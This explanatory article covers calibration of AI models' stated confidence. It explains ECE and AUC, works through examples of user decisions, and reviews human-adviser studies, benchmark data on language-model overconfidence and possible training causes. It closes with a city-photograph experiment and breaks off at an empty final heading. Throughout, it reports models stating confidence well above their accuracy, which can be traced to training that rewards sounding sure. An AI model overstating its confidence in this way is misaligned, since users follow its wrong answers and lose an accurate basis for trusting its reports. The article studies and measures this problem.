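# Whether an AI's stated confidence helps or harms its users when that confidence is biased

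## What it means for an AI's stated confidence to be biased

Many AI systems give their answers with a stated confidence, which is a number, label or phrase indicating how likely the answer is to be right. A chatbot may write "I'm fairly sure that…", a program that reads X-rays may print "fracture, 87%", and a tool that screens loan applications may mark a recommendation "high confidence". The user has to decide whether to follow the answer, and the stated confidence is often the only guide that comes with it.

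Users can follow an AI when it is wrong (over-reliance) or reject its advice when it is right (under-reliance). Stated confidence should reduce the harm from both errors when it matches the AI's real accuracy. Biased confidence, which departs from accuracy in a systematic way, may increase that harm, and it isn't obvious in advance whether users then do better or worse than with no stated confidence at all. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports this bias in language models, the systems behind chatbots, whose confidence exceeds their accuracy on average.

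A model's stated confidence, which is normally all that users see, differs from its internal probabilities. A language model generates text in small pieces (tokens) and computes a probability for each, and researchers can use these probabilities to measure a kind of confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model's internal probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is not, or the reverse.

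### Calibration

An AI system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives at 80%, about 80% are right; of those at 60%, about 60%; and so on for every value $p$ that it uses:

$$P(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{stated confidence} = p) = p$$

Bias in stated confidence is a pattern across many answers. A single wrong answer given with 90% confidence does not show bias, because a calibrated system gets one in ten such answers wrong. A system is overconfident when its stated confidence is higher than the rate at which it is right, and underconfident when its stated confidence is lower. The same system can be overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others.

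The usual summary measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort $N$ answers into $M$ bands by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band $B_m$, and average the gaps, weighting each band by the number of answers in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a system gives 100 answers that fall into three bands:

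| Average stated confidence | Answers | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 20 | 13 | 65% | 10 points too low |
| 75% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 5 points too high |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points too high |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.11, or 11 percentage points. The formula drops the sign of each gap, so the ECE doesn't show whether the system is overconfident or underconfident. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues note this limit when they use the measure in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). In the table, average confidence is 81% and accuracy is 74%, so the net overconfidence is 7 points. This is less than the ECE because the underconfident band offsets part of the overconfidence in the others. The ECE also depends on where researchers set the edges of the bands, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain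 that papers rarely justify this choice.

### Discrimination

A system that is right on 70% of questions and states 70% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but its stated confidence doesn't help the user tell which answers are more likely to be right. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, use such a constant predictor to argue that calibration is insufficient on its own. They add that calibration holds only relative to a particular set of questions. If the system is right on 90% of easy questions and 50% of an equal number of hard ones, its stated confidence is 20 points too low on the easy questions and 20 points too high on the hard ones.

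What the constant system lacks is discrimination: the ability of confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones, whatever its general level. The standard measure is the area under the curve (AUC, or AUROC). Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random. The AUC is the chance that the right one has the higher confidence $C$, with half credit for ties:

$$\text{AUC} = P(C_{\text{right}} > C_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(C_{\text{right}} = C_{\text{wrong}})$$

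An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and anything below 0.5 means that the system tends to state higher confidence in its wrong answers than in its correct ones. The credit for ties matters when a system uses only a few distinct confidence values. Steyvers and colleagues leave it out of their printed formula, which, read literally, would give a system that always states the same confidence an AUC of 0 instead of 0.5.

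AUC depends only on the order of the confidence values. If a system's designers add ten points to every value, the AUC doesn't change, even though calibration may get much worse. A system that gives 99% confidence to all its right answers and 98% to all its wrong ones has a perfect AUC but is far too confident in its wrong answers.

Conversely, a model with good calibration but middling discrimination still faces a hard trade-off between avoiding errors and keeping valid answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a well-calibrated signal with an AUC of 0.71, in line with the average in the literature it reviews. To cut its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model would have to discard 52% of its valid answers.

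The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better. The constant "70%" system scores 0.21. If it stated 90% on its easy questions and 50% on its hard ones, it would score 0.17.

### One hundred questions

To see how much bias can harm a user, suppose she is right 65% of the time on her own, on every kind of question. She follows the AI when its stated confidence exceeds 65% and otherwise gives her own answer. The AI answers 100 questions. It is 90% accurate on the 50 easy ones and 50% accurate on the 50 hard ones. The user can tell easy questions from hard ones only by the AI's stated confidence.

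If that confidence is calibrated, she follows the AI on the easy questions and gets 45 right, and she trusts herself on the hard ones and gets 32.5 right on average, for a total of 77.5. If the AI doesn't state its confidence and she knows only that it is right 70% of the time overall, she follows it on every question and gets 70 right. Calibrated confidence therefore gives her 7.5 more right answers per 100 questions.

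If the AI is instead overconfident and shows 98% on the easy questions and 70% on the hard ones, both values exceed 65%, so she always follows it and gets 70% right. The stated confidence no longer helps her, but she does no worse than she would without it. Underconfidence does more damage in this case. If the AI shows 60% and 30%, she never follows it and gets 65% right. A reversed signal, with 50% shown on the easy questions and 90% on the hard ones, is the worst of the three. She then overrules the AI on the easy questions, where it is strong, and follows it on the hard ones, where it is weak. She gets 57.5% right, well below the 65% she would get without any AI.

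Overconfidence can leave a user worse off than no stated confidence at all. It looks harmless here because the AI is better than the user on average, so following it blindly is a decent policy. If the AI's accuracies were instead 80% and 30%, it would be right on only 55 questions in 100, and a user who saw no confidence would do best to ignore it and get 65. An overconfident signal (95% and 70%) would lead her to follow the AI on every question and get 55. With a calibrated signal, she would get 72.5.

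| Signal | Right answers, AI accurate at 90% and 50% | Right answers, AI accurate at 80% and 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 77.5 | 72.5 |
| No confidence shown | 70 | 65 |
| Overconfident | 70 | 55 |
| Underconfident (both values below 65%) | 65 | 65 |
| Reversed | 57.5 | 47.5 |

A biased signal can therefore be worse than none. The direction of the bias determines which error grows. With the weaker AI, the overconfident signal leads the user to follow 45 wrong answers, against 10 with the calibrated one. With the stronger AI, the underconfident signal leads her to set aside 70 right answers, against 25. (Even calibrated confidence doesn't bring these counts to zero, since the user still has to treat all the questions at a given confidence value alike.)

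Medical statisticians see the same pattern in models that predict a patient's risk, which they compare with treating everyone and treating no one. *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* explains how overestimated risks can leave patients worse off than if no one were treated, and how underestimated risks can leave them worse off than if everyone were. These are the losses in the table, with "follow the AI" in place of "treat". Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, prove that calibration prevents these losses. A decision maker who applies the right threshold to calibrated predictions never does worse, on average, than with any other fixed threshold, including the two extremes of always treating and never treating.

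The medical literature also uses "harmful" in two senses. One convention calls miscalibration clinically harmful only if it makes a model less beneficial than both treating everyone and treating no one. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues, in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, think this too lenient, because a biased model may beat both policies and still do much worse than it would after correction. An AI's stated confidence can likewise be compared with no signal, which is the lenient standard, or with an accurate signal, which is the strict one. The overconfident AI with accuracies of 90% and 50% is harmful only by the strict standard.

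### What a user who knows the bias can recover

All these losses come from taking the numbers at face value. In *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, Hu and Wu (2024) give the example of a forecast that alternates between a 40% and a 60% chance of rain, when it actually rains after 20% of the "40%" forecasts and 80% of the "60%" forecasts. Someone who has seen enough forecasts and outcomes can learn to read "40%" as 20% and "60%" as 80%. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) proves that, for yes-or-no decisions, the best way to use a biased score is to convert it to the accuracy it corresponds to and then apply the ordinary threshold.

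In the 100-question example, a user who knows that "98%" means 90% and "70%" means 50% is back at 77.5 right answers. She can get the same result without converting the numbers by raising her cut-off from 65% to, say, 80%, because the AI still states higher confidence on every easy question than on every hard one. For the underconfident AI, she would lower the cut-off to somewhere between 30% and 60%. In both cases the bias shifts and stretches the scale but preserves the order, so she can still tell which answers to prefer. The AUC, which reflects this order, is 0.74 for the calibrated, overconfident and underconfident signals, and 0.26 for the reversed one.

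A user who knew about the reversal could correct for it too, though only by following the AI when it seems least sure, not by moving the cut-off. But if overconfidence raises the AI's stated confidence to "99%" for both kinds of question, no relabelling will let the user tell them apart.

A user also needs fairly exact knowledge of the bias. Rothblum and Yona work out what she should do if she knows only that the AI's numbers may be off by up to some amount, in an unknown direction. They minimise the worst-case regret, meaning the largest possible shortfall compared with the best cut-off in hindsight. By that criterion, a user with a cut-off of 65% who suspects errors of up to 20 points should keep it at 65%. Adjusting helps only when the cut-off is close to 0% or 100%, where one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. A general suspicion that the AI's confidence is unreliable therefore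 gives this user no reason to change her cut-off; she needs to know which way it errs. Whether people learn this from experience is an empirical question.

Some bias does no harm even to a trusting user. In Hu and Wu's rain example the ECE is 0.2, but a person who takes an umbrella whenever the stated chance is at least 50% acts as she would if she were shown the true frequencies. Likewise, if the AI with accuracies of 90% and 50% showed 98% and 60%, the user would still get 77.5, because 60% stays below her cut-off. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) examines whether a perfectly calibrated predictor is always better than a miscalibrated one. It isn't in this case, because the constant "70%" is calibrated but yields only 70.

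But whether such a bias is harmless depends on the user. A user who is right 55% of the time on her own would follow the AI when its stated confidence is 60% and get 70 answers in 100 right, whereas calibrated confidence would have given her 72.5. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) states a theorem that every decision maker, whatever the stakes, can act on calibrated predictions as if they were true. For biased predictions, Hu and Wu show that a trusting user loses at most twice the ECE per decision when payoffs are between 0 and 1. The overconfident signal of 98% and 70% has an ECE of 0.14, so no user could lose more than 28 answers in 100 by trusting it, and this user loses 7.5.

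The example assumes a user who is equally good at every question, but real users are surer of some judgments than of others. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) considers the AI's confidence together with the user's, for users who become more inclined to bet on an outcome as either rises. Such users need human alignment: the outcome must never be less likely when one confidence is higher and the other is no lower. Calibration doesn't guarantee this. Suppose an AI forecasts rain at 60% or at 80%, and at each value the user is unsure half the time and confident of rain the other half. When the AI says 60%, rain follows in 70% of the cases where she is unsure and 50% of those where she is confident. When it says 80%, the figures are 60% and 100%. Both forecasts are calibrated, since the averages are 60% and 80%. Yet when she is unsure, rain is less likely after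 the higher forecast, so trusting that forecast more misleads her.

### Confident human advisers

These calculations assume a user who either believes the numbers or corrects them precisely. Psychologists have studied how people respond to confident human sources, and their findings are mixed.

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) had students evaluate two fictional financial advisers who judged how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated. The other was overconfident, giving a stock an 80% chance of rising, for example, when the first gave it 65%. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and thought him more knowledgeable, even though both advisers always agreed on whether a stock was more likely than not to rise and were right equally often. Price and Stone use the term "confidence heuristic"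 for this tendency to take confidence as a sign of accuracy.

In the first of two experiments in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007), 48 students read versions of a courtroom transcript. They found a witness who was absolutely sure more credible than an uncertain one, but when the witness turned out to have made an error, they found the sure witness less credible (described in Jarrett, 2007, *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*). In *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)*, Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008) interpret this to mean that people assume confidence is a valid cue until they learn how well a source's confidence has matched its accuracy.

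If that is right, a lot depends on whether people get feedback telling them the right answer. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, varied this feedback. Their 377 participants guessed people's weights from photographs, with advice from an adviser who was either very confident (95% on average) or not (30%), and who was either right or wrong on all five photographs. Participants who got no feedback moved their estimates 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's figure and 60% of the way towards an unconfident one's, and whether the adviser was right made no difference. With free feedback, how far they moved depended on whether the adviser was right, and the confident but wrong adviser received the lowest credibility ratings of all. Participants did not significantly penalise advisers who were right but unsure. The paper, like the witness studies, uses "calibration"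 to mean being confident when right and unsure when wrong, which is closer to discrimination.

In another condition, participants could buy feedback with one of the lottery tickets they were earning. This feedback could have shown that an adviser's confidence was unfounded, but that confidence made people less likely to buy it. Only 35% of those with a confident adviser bought it at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident adviser.

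## How far language models' stated confidence is off

Language models are about nine percentage points too confident on average, according to *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. The paper tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. Five were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and six were ordinary chat models. Each model gave answers and the probability that each answer was right. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

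The questions came from six sets. Four were conventional tests: true-or-false trivia, science trivia, reading comprehension from the SAT (a US college admission test) and logic puzzles from the LSAT (the law school equivalent). In the fifth, HaluEval, the researchers gave the model an answer that was false about half the time, told the model the answer was its own, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The sixth, LifeEval, asked how long a person would live. The table shows average stated confidence, then the share of right answers, for three of the models.

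| Question set | GPT-4o (chat) | Claude Sonnet 4 (reasoning) | o3 (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT logic puzzles | 86% / 36% | 71% / 45% | 82% / 97% |
| HaluEval (supplied answers) | 76% / 52% | 96% / 52% | 54% / 52% |
| True-or-false trivia | 93% / 85% | 92% / 84% | 83% / 86% |
| LifeEval | 60% / 55% | 50% / 54% | 54% / 54% |
| SAT reading | 79% / 93% | 83% / 99% | 76% / 98% |
| Science trivia | 92% / 97% | 92% / 97% | 83% / 98% |

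GPT-4o's confidence on the logic puzzles was 50 points too high, and a user who trusted it would have followed a wrong answer almost two times in three. The average model was overconfident, but OpenAI's o3 gave confidence at least 15 points too low on three of the six question sets. The logic results rest on only 86 of the 230 puzzles, because the researchers kept only those that every model had answered in a usable form. Across all the sets, they also dropped 54 answers in which a model hedged with words like "maybe".

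### The hard-easy effect

Models were most overconfident on the hardest questions, while most were underconfident on the easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect and have studied it in people since the 1970s. Comparing question sets can't establish the effect on its own, because logic puzzles and science trivia differ in more than difficulty. LifeEval was designed to vary the difficulty while keeping the task the same. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age they have already reached. The model guesses their age at death and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real probability comes from US government life tables.

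With a margin of 20 years, the models' average stated confidence was 81% and the real probability was 92%. With a margin of one year, their confidence was 34% and the real probability was 10%. Their confidence therefore fell a little over half as much as the real probability did.

The researchers also calculated how steeply each model's overconfidence rises with difficulty. Because most guesses were close to the best possible, a slope of 1 means roughly that stated confidence doesn't change with difficulty, and a slope of 0 means roughly that it falls as much as difficulty rises. Claude Haiku 3, a chat model, had a slope of 0.996. The average was 0.73 for chat models and 0.17 for reasoning models.

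Some of that improvement may come from memory, because the life tables are public. An automated check found clear use of specific table values in about 70% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of those from o3. But it found almost no clear cases for the two Claude reasoning models, whose slopes (0.18 and 0.33) were still lower than those of all but one chat model. The hard-easy effect persisted among the answers that showed no sign of memorised values.

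A model can show this effect just because it is bad at distinguishing hard questions from easy ones. Suppose it answers 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones correctly, but its stated confidence is 80% on the easy ones and 75% on the hard ones. It is then 10 points underconfident on easy questions and 25 points overconfident on hard ones. With equal numbers of each, it is 7.5 points overconfident overall. With four easy questions for every hard one, it is 3 points underconfident. The nine-point average therefore depends partly on which questions the researchers chose. A user who learns to discount a model's confidence on hard questions would also be wrong to apply the same discount to easy ones.

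People are overconfident too, but they seem better at adjusting their confidence after a task. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study that compared people with successive versions of four chatbots over two years. People who had done badly on a task became somewhat less overconfident. The study's lead author, Cash, said the chatbots "tended, if anything, to get more overconfident".

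### Separating right answers from wrong ones

Discrimination is also limited. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* collects AUC values from the literature, most of which are between 0.70 and 0.85 for realistic factual questions. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini between 0.68 and 0.72 on facts in biographies. Some of these values measure something a user would not see. For example, one reviewed paper reports an average of 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task for semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of a model's answer varies when researchers ask the same question repeatedly.

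Good calibration doesn't remove this limit, as a small example shows. A model answers 100 questions, gets 75 right, and uses three confidence values, each of them accurate:

| Stated confidence | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 36 | 4 |
| 70% | 28 | 12 |
| 55% | 11 | 9 |

The AUC is 0.69. If the designers want at most five wrong answers per 100 questions, they can have the model say "I don't know" whenever its confidence is below some cut-off. The cut-off has to exclude both lower bands, which also removes 39 of the 75 right answers, or 52%. In the middle band, 28 right answers and 12 wrong ones all have a stated confidence of 70%, so no cut-off can separate them. Better calibration can't help, because the stated confidence already matches the model's accuracy in each band.

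The 52% figure in the previous section comes from a simulation that used 25,000 artificial answers and a continuous range of confidence. The simulation's 5% target is also a share of all questions, including those the model declines, so about 12% of the answers the model still gives are wrong. The model would lose fewer right answers if its confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. It would lose about 28% of them at an AUC of 0.85, and less than 5% only at 0.95 or above. No current method comes near an AUC of 0.95 on questions that require a lot of knowledge.

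The useful information in a model's internal confidence may not reach users. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* also describes a test of whether a model's wording matches its internal confidence, which researchers estimate by repeating a question and counting how often the new answers contradict the first. Another language model then rates how decisive the wording sounds. A perfect match scores 1, and a model whose wording is unrelated to its internal confidence would score 0.5. Leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

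### The trend in newer models

The longest public series of calibration results comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions that the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors (2026) describe in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Models state their confidence with each answer. The leaderboard reports the root-mean-square gap between stated confidence and accuracy across confidence bands. Squaring the gaps makes large ones count for more than they do in the expected calibration error (ECE).

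Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that when the test launched in early 2025, models answered fewer than 10% of questions correctly and their stated confidence was off by more than 80 points. They were stating something like 90% confidence in answers that were nearly always wrong. But the organisers had accepted only questions that several leading models of the time had answered wrongly, so the test shows overconfidence near its worst.

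Calibration errors have fallen since. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, April 2025) reported that these two models had significantly lower errors than their predecessors. In August 2025, the five most accurate models on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* had errors between 34 and 72 points. On the 2026 leaderboard, the five most accurate models with a listed error have errors between 20 and 51 points.

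It's less clear that models now state lower confidence. Between these two leaderboards, the average error of the top five fell by 13 points, from 53 to 40, while their average accuracy rose by 26 points, from 21% to 47%. A model that becomes more accurate without changing its stated confidence becomes less overconfident, so the gain in accuracy could account for the whole improvement. Errors also differ a lot between models with similar accuracy. One that gets 46.5% of the questions right has an error of 20, so its average confidence is at most about 67%. Two others have errors of 51, about what they would get by stating more than 95% confidence every time.

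Developers report hallucination, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact, more often than they report how far a model's stated confidence is off. Anthropic describes hallucination as "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, says that this model did better than any earlier Claude model on nearly every measure of honesty. The trend may not be steady. A Hacker News commenter's summary of the report on Claude Fable 5 lists more hallucination than in Opus 4.8, though a forum comment is weak evidence. A model can also make fewer false statements and still be just as overconfident about the ones that remain. Conversely, *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* cites studies in which reasoning models hallucinated more than other models but expressed their confidence better.

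### Subjects, languages and personas

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 on high-school, college and expert questions in physics, chemistry and biology. At college level, Llama 3 answered 90% of the biology questions correctly, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 1 point, but only 56% of the chemistry questions, with an ECE of 30. GPT-4o's ECE ranged from 3 points on high-school biology to 49 on expert chemistry. ECE mostly rose as accuracy fell, so these differences look like the hard-easy effect again rather than a special weakness in chemistry.

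Confidence can rise as accuracy falls. GPT-4o stated 77% confidence on a sample of 100 ordinary factual questions and got 74% right. On 100 questions from SimpleQA, a harder test of short facts, it stated 87% confidence and got 31% right.

The wording of the request also matters. Xu and colleagues also asked the models to estimate how many of ten questions they could answer correctly, without answering them. This reduced GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) on expert chemistry from 49 points to 16. But it raised Llama 3's ECE on college biology from 1 point to 17, so part of the improvement probably comes from generally lower confidence.

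With the same method, all three models gave higher estimates when prompted to adopt the persona of an "expert" and lower ones as a "layman", although their accuracy hardly changed. A company that instructs its chatbot to act as a medical specialist might therefore raise the chatbot's stated confidence without improving its answers. Llama 3 and Claude 3 Sonnet also gave lower estimates when playing a woman than when playing a man, while GPT-4o's estimates barely differed. The paper contradicts itself on race. Its introduction describes the Asian persona as more confident than the others, but its conclusion lists it among the underconfident ones.

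The clearest evidence on differences between languages is about accuracy. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) reports that several leading models lost close to half their accuracy on a Slovenian reasoning test when the questions were in a regional dialect instead of the standard language. If stated confidence falls less than accuracy on the dialect questions, as it does on other hard questions, the models would be more overconfident with dialect speakers than with speakers of standard Slovenian. This prediction is based on the hard-easy effect and still needs a direct test.

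### Possible causes in training

Random error in judging difficulty can produce the hard-easy effect by itself, but two common explanations for overconfidence involve how developers grade and train their models.

Kalai and colleagues, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), blame grading. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right then earns 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting ignorance, so guessing is never worse. If a wrong answer instead cost a point, a guess with a chance $p$ of being right would earn

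$$p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$$

on average, and guessing would pay only above 50%. Developers who train models on the usual scores, or choose between versions by them, therefore favour models that always answer.

The arithmetic is sound, and the behaviour of current models fits it. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* reports that on a revised version of SimpleQA, most leading models seldom decline a question and make many errors as a result. Humanity's Last Exam ranks models by accuracy, although Scale Labs prints calibration error alongside and stresses its importance. But the argument is better at explaining why models guess than why they state 90% confidence, since a model that guessed and stated 20% would get the same score. Grading by accuracy alone removes any reward for honest confidence, but it doesn't push confidence up.

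The second explanation, training on human ratings, does push models toward overconfidence. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers fit a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. If raters prefer an assured answer to a hesitant one when they can't tell which is right, this training rewards the language model for sounding sure whether or not it is right. The students in Price and Stone's experiment similarly preferred the overconfident financial adviser.

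*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* suggests that models become overconfident because human raters prefer assured answers, but it doesn't test this. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* cites several studies in which models were well calibrated after their initial training on text and became more overconfident in later stages. At least part of the problem therefore arises in those later stages, which include training on human ratings. But developers do other things in these stages too, so the studies don't show that the raters' preference is responsible. Much of this evidence also concerns models' internal probabilities, not their stated confidence. For GPT-4o and two Llama models, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found stated confidence slightly better calibrated than the internal probabilities.

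The text that models first learn from may also contribute to overconfidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* points out that this text is mostly authoritative in tone, so a model that imitates it will seldom express doubt, even before anyone has rated its answers. These explanations don't easily account for o3, which was underconfident on most of the question sets.

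## An experiment with city photographs and an AI that is too sure or not sure enough

An average error of nine points, like that of the language models in the previous section, may be large enough to matter to users. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which first appeared as *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested errors of about that size. People identified cities in photographs with help from an AI whose confidence was, on average, accurate, 10 points too high or 10 points too low. Either bias cut the benefit people got from the AI by roughly 40%. Few people noticed the bias, and telling them about it hardly improved their results.

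### The set-up

The researchers recruited 252 participants online and showed them photographs of New York, Chicago and San Francisco. For each photograph, participants chose a city and moved a slider to show how sure they were. The screen then displayed the AI's answer and its confidence, as a percentage with a coloured bar, and participants gave a final answer. Everyone practised on ten photographs, filled in a survey about the AI, and then judged thirty more photographs without learning the right answers.

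The "AI" was a script with answers fixed in advance. It was right on 7 of the 10 practice photographs and 21 of the 30 main ones, and its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80% depending on the group. Because its accuracy was 70% in every group, differences between the groups can be attributed to its confidence, apart from chance differences between the people in them. People working alone got 65.1% of the photographs right, so the AI was only slightly more accurate.

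The thirty main photographs formed three sets of ten, on which the AI was right 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. The calibrated AI's confidence centred on those values, while the overconfident AI's was 10 points higher on each set and the underconfident AI's was 10 points lower. All three therefore ranked the sets in the same order, and their confidence was only a modest guide to which answers were wrong (an AUC of about 0.61, ignoring the small variations within each set). A participant who knew the size of the bias could have added or subtracted 10 points and had the same information as someone with the calibrated AI.

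### What biased confidence did to people's answers

In Experiment 1, 126 people worked with one of the three AIs, 42 with each, and got no feedback even in the practice round.

| AI's average confidence | Adoption | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40.5% | 29.6% | 83.3% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57.0% | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 points |
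| 80% (overconfident) | 69.6% | 41.3% | 73.2% | 7.2 points |

When the AI's answer differed from their own, people switched to it more often if the AI was more confident. The switching rate rose from 40.5% to 69.6% as the AI's average confidence rose by 20 points, though its answers were equally good. Both biased AIs improved people's accuracy from first answer to final answer significantly less than the calibrated one did.

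The other two rates need care. Li and colleagues, who call them misuse and disuse, define them in words, as the percentage of tasks on which a participant switched to a wrong AI answer or did not switch to a right one. They don't say which tasks they divide by. For under-reliance, the published averages fit only one denominator, the 21 photographs on which the AI was right. If $s_R$ is the number of times a participant switched to a right AI answer,

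$$\text{under-reliance} = \frac{21 - s_R}{21}$$

This rate also counts photographs on which the participant already had the right answer and had no reason to switch. Someone who was right on 65% of these photographs before seeing the advice would have an under-reliance rate of 65% even if she followed the AI every time. The 83.3% therefore doesn't mean that people rejected the AI's correct advice five times out of six.

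The denominator for over-reliance is less certain. The AI was wrong on nine photographs, but most of the published averages can't be averages of ninths. They come closer to the share of all switches that went to a wrong answer. If $s_W$ is the number of times a participant switched to a wrong AI answer, the formula is probably

$$\text{over-reliance} = \frac{s_W}{s_R + s_W}$$

On this reading, the rate can stay the same when people follow wrong advice less often, if they also follow right advice less often. That may be why the rate is no lower with the underconfident AI than with the calibrated one.

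Counting answers avoids these difficulties. Each group gave 1,260 final answers (42 people × 30 photographs). The under-reliance rate shows how many wrong answers people corrected by switching to the AI's. Subtracting the net gain in right answers from that number gives the number of right answers they gave up for wrong ones, assuming people either kept their own answer or took the AI's.

| AI | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers given up | Net gain |
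|---|---|---|---|
| Underconfident | 147 | 65 | 82 |
| Calibrated | 238 | 88 | 150 |
| Overconfident | 236 | 145 | 91 |

Because the AI was underconfident, people missed 91 corrections and avoided 23 mistakes. Suppose people's first answers were right 65% of the time whether or not the AI was right. Then people with the calibrated AI rejected about 23% of the advice that would have corrected them, and people with the underconfident AI rejected about 52%. By this estimate, real under-reliance more than doubled, a much larger increase than the published rise from 73.0% to 83.3%.

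The overconfident AI led people to give up 57 more right answers than the calibrated one did. By the same estimate, they abandoned about 59% of the right answers that the AI contradicted, compared with 36% in the calibrated group. Oddly, they corrected no more of their wrong answers. People who are more willing to follow an AI should follow more of its right advice as well as more of its wrong advice, and more corrections were possible, since the calibrated group had left roughly 70 wrong answers uncorrected. Li and colleagues don't explain this, but chance differences between the groups may have played a part.

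Li and colleagues also report that over-reliance and under-reliance "fully mediated" the effect of bias on accuracy, meaning that bias affected accuracy only through them. This is nearly true by definition, because the gain in accuracy is the number of corrected answers minus the number of right answers given up.

The gains are larger than the simple rule in the first section would predict. Suppose a participant is right 65% of the time on every set and follows the AI whenever its confidence is higher. She would follow the calibrated AI on the two easier sets and get about 72% right overall, compared with about 70% with either biased AI. Adding the measured gains to the unaided accuracy gives about 77% with the calibrated AI and about 72% with the biased ones. People evidently had some idea of which of their own answers were likely to be wrong and combined this with the AI's confidence, so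 a biased signal reduced their accuracy more than it would have reduced the accuracy of someone applying the simple rule.

### Why so few people noticed

After the practice round, participants were told what "unconfident", "well-calibrated" and "overconfident" meant and asked which term fitted their AI. Only 11 of the 42 people with the overconfident AI (26%) and 12 of the 42 with the underconfident one (29%) chose correctly. Most of the others thought that their AI was well calibrated. With the calibrated AI, 32 of 42 were right, but this is weak evidence that they noticed its calibration, since "well-calibrated" was the most popular choice in every group. People's trust in the AI's answers, its confidence and its general ability also didn't differ significantly between the three AIs.

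Without feedback, participants had little evidence of the AI's accuracy beyond how often it agreed with them. Suppose a participant is right 65% of the time, her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, and each mistake is equally likely to be either of the two wrong cities. An AI that is right 70% of the time would then agree with her on an average of 5.1 of the 10 practice photographs. An AI that really was right 80% of the time would agree with her on 5.6. That difference is too small for anyone to detect in ten photographs, so the low recognition rates don't show that participants were careless or gullible.

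More practice might not have helped much, because people's own confidence is an unstable standard for judging an AI's. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports a randomised experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgments moved towards the AI's confidence and stayed there after the AI was gone. For most people, this made their own confidence a poorer guide to their accuracy. Someone who judges an overconfident AI by how sure she feels may be using a standard that the AI has already shifted.

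People can miss much larger faults than a 10-point bias. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five questions about science, logic and probability with a chatbot that argued for an assigned answer. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, a chatbot that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time and one that was always wrong 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the chatbot that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time and the one that was always wrong 48%, so the wrong one was at least as persuasive.

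Jones and colleagues chose questions that people find hard. In a preliminary test, students got 47% of them right when choosing between two options, which is no better than guessing, so participants had little knowledge with which to check the chatbot. People do better than guessing with the city photographs. But the fault in their chatbot was a total lack of accuracy, which is easier to spot than overconfidence. To spot overconfidence, a user has to estimate how often the AI is right and compare that with its stated confidence.

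### Telling people about the bias

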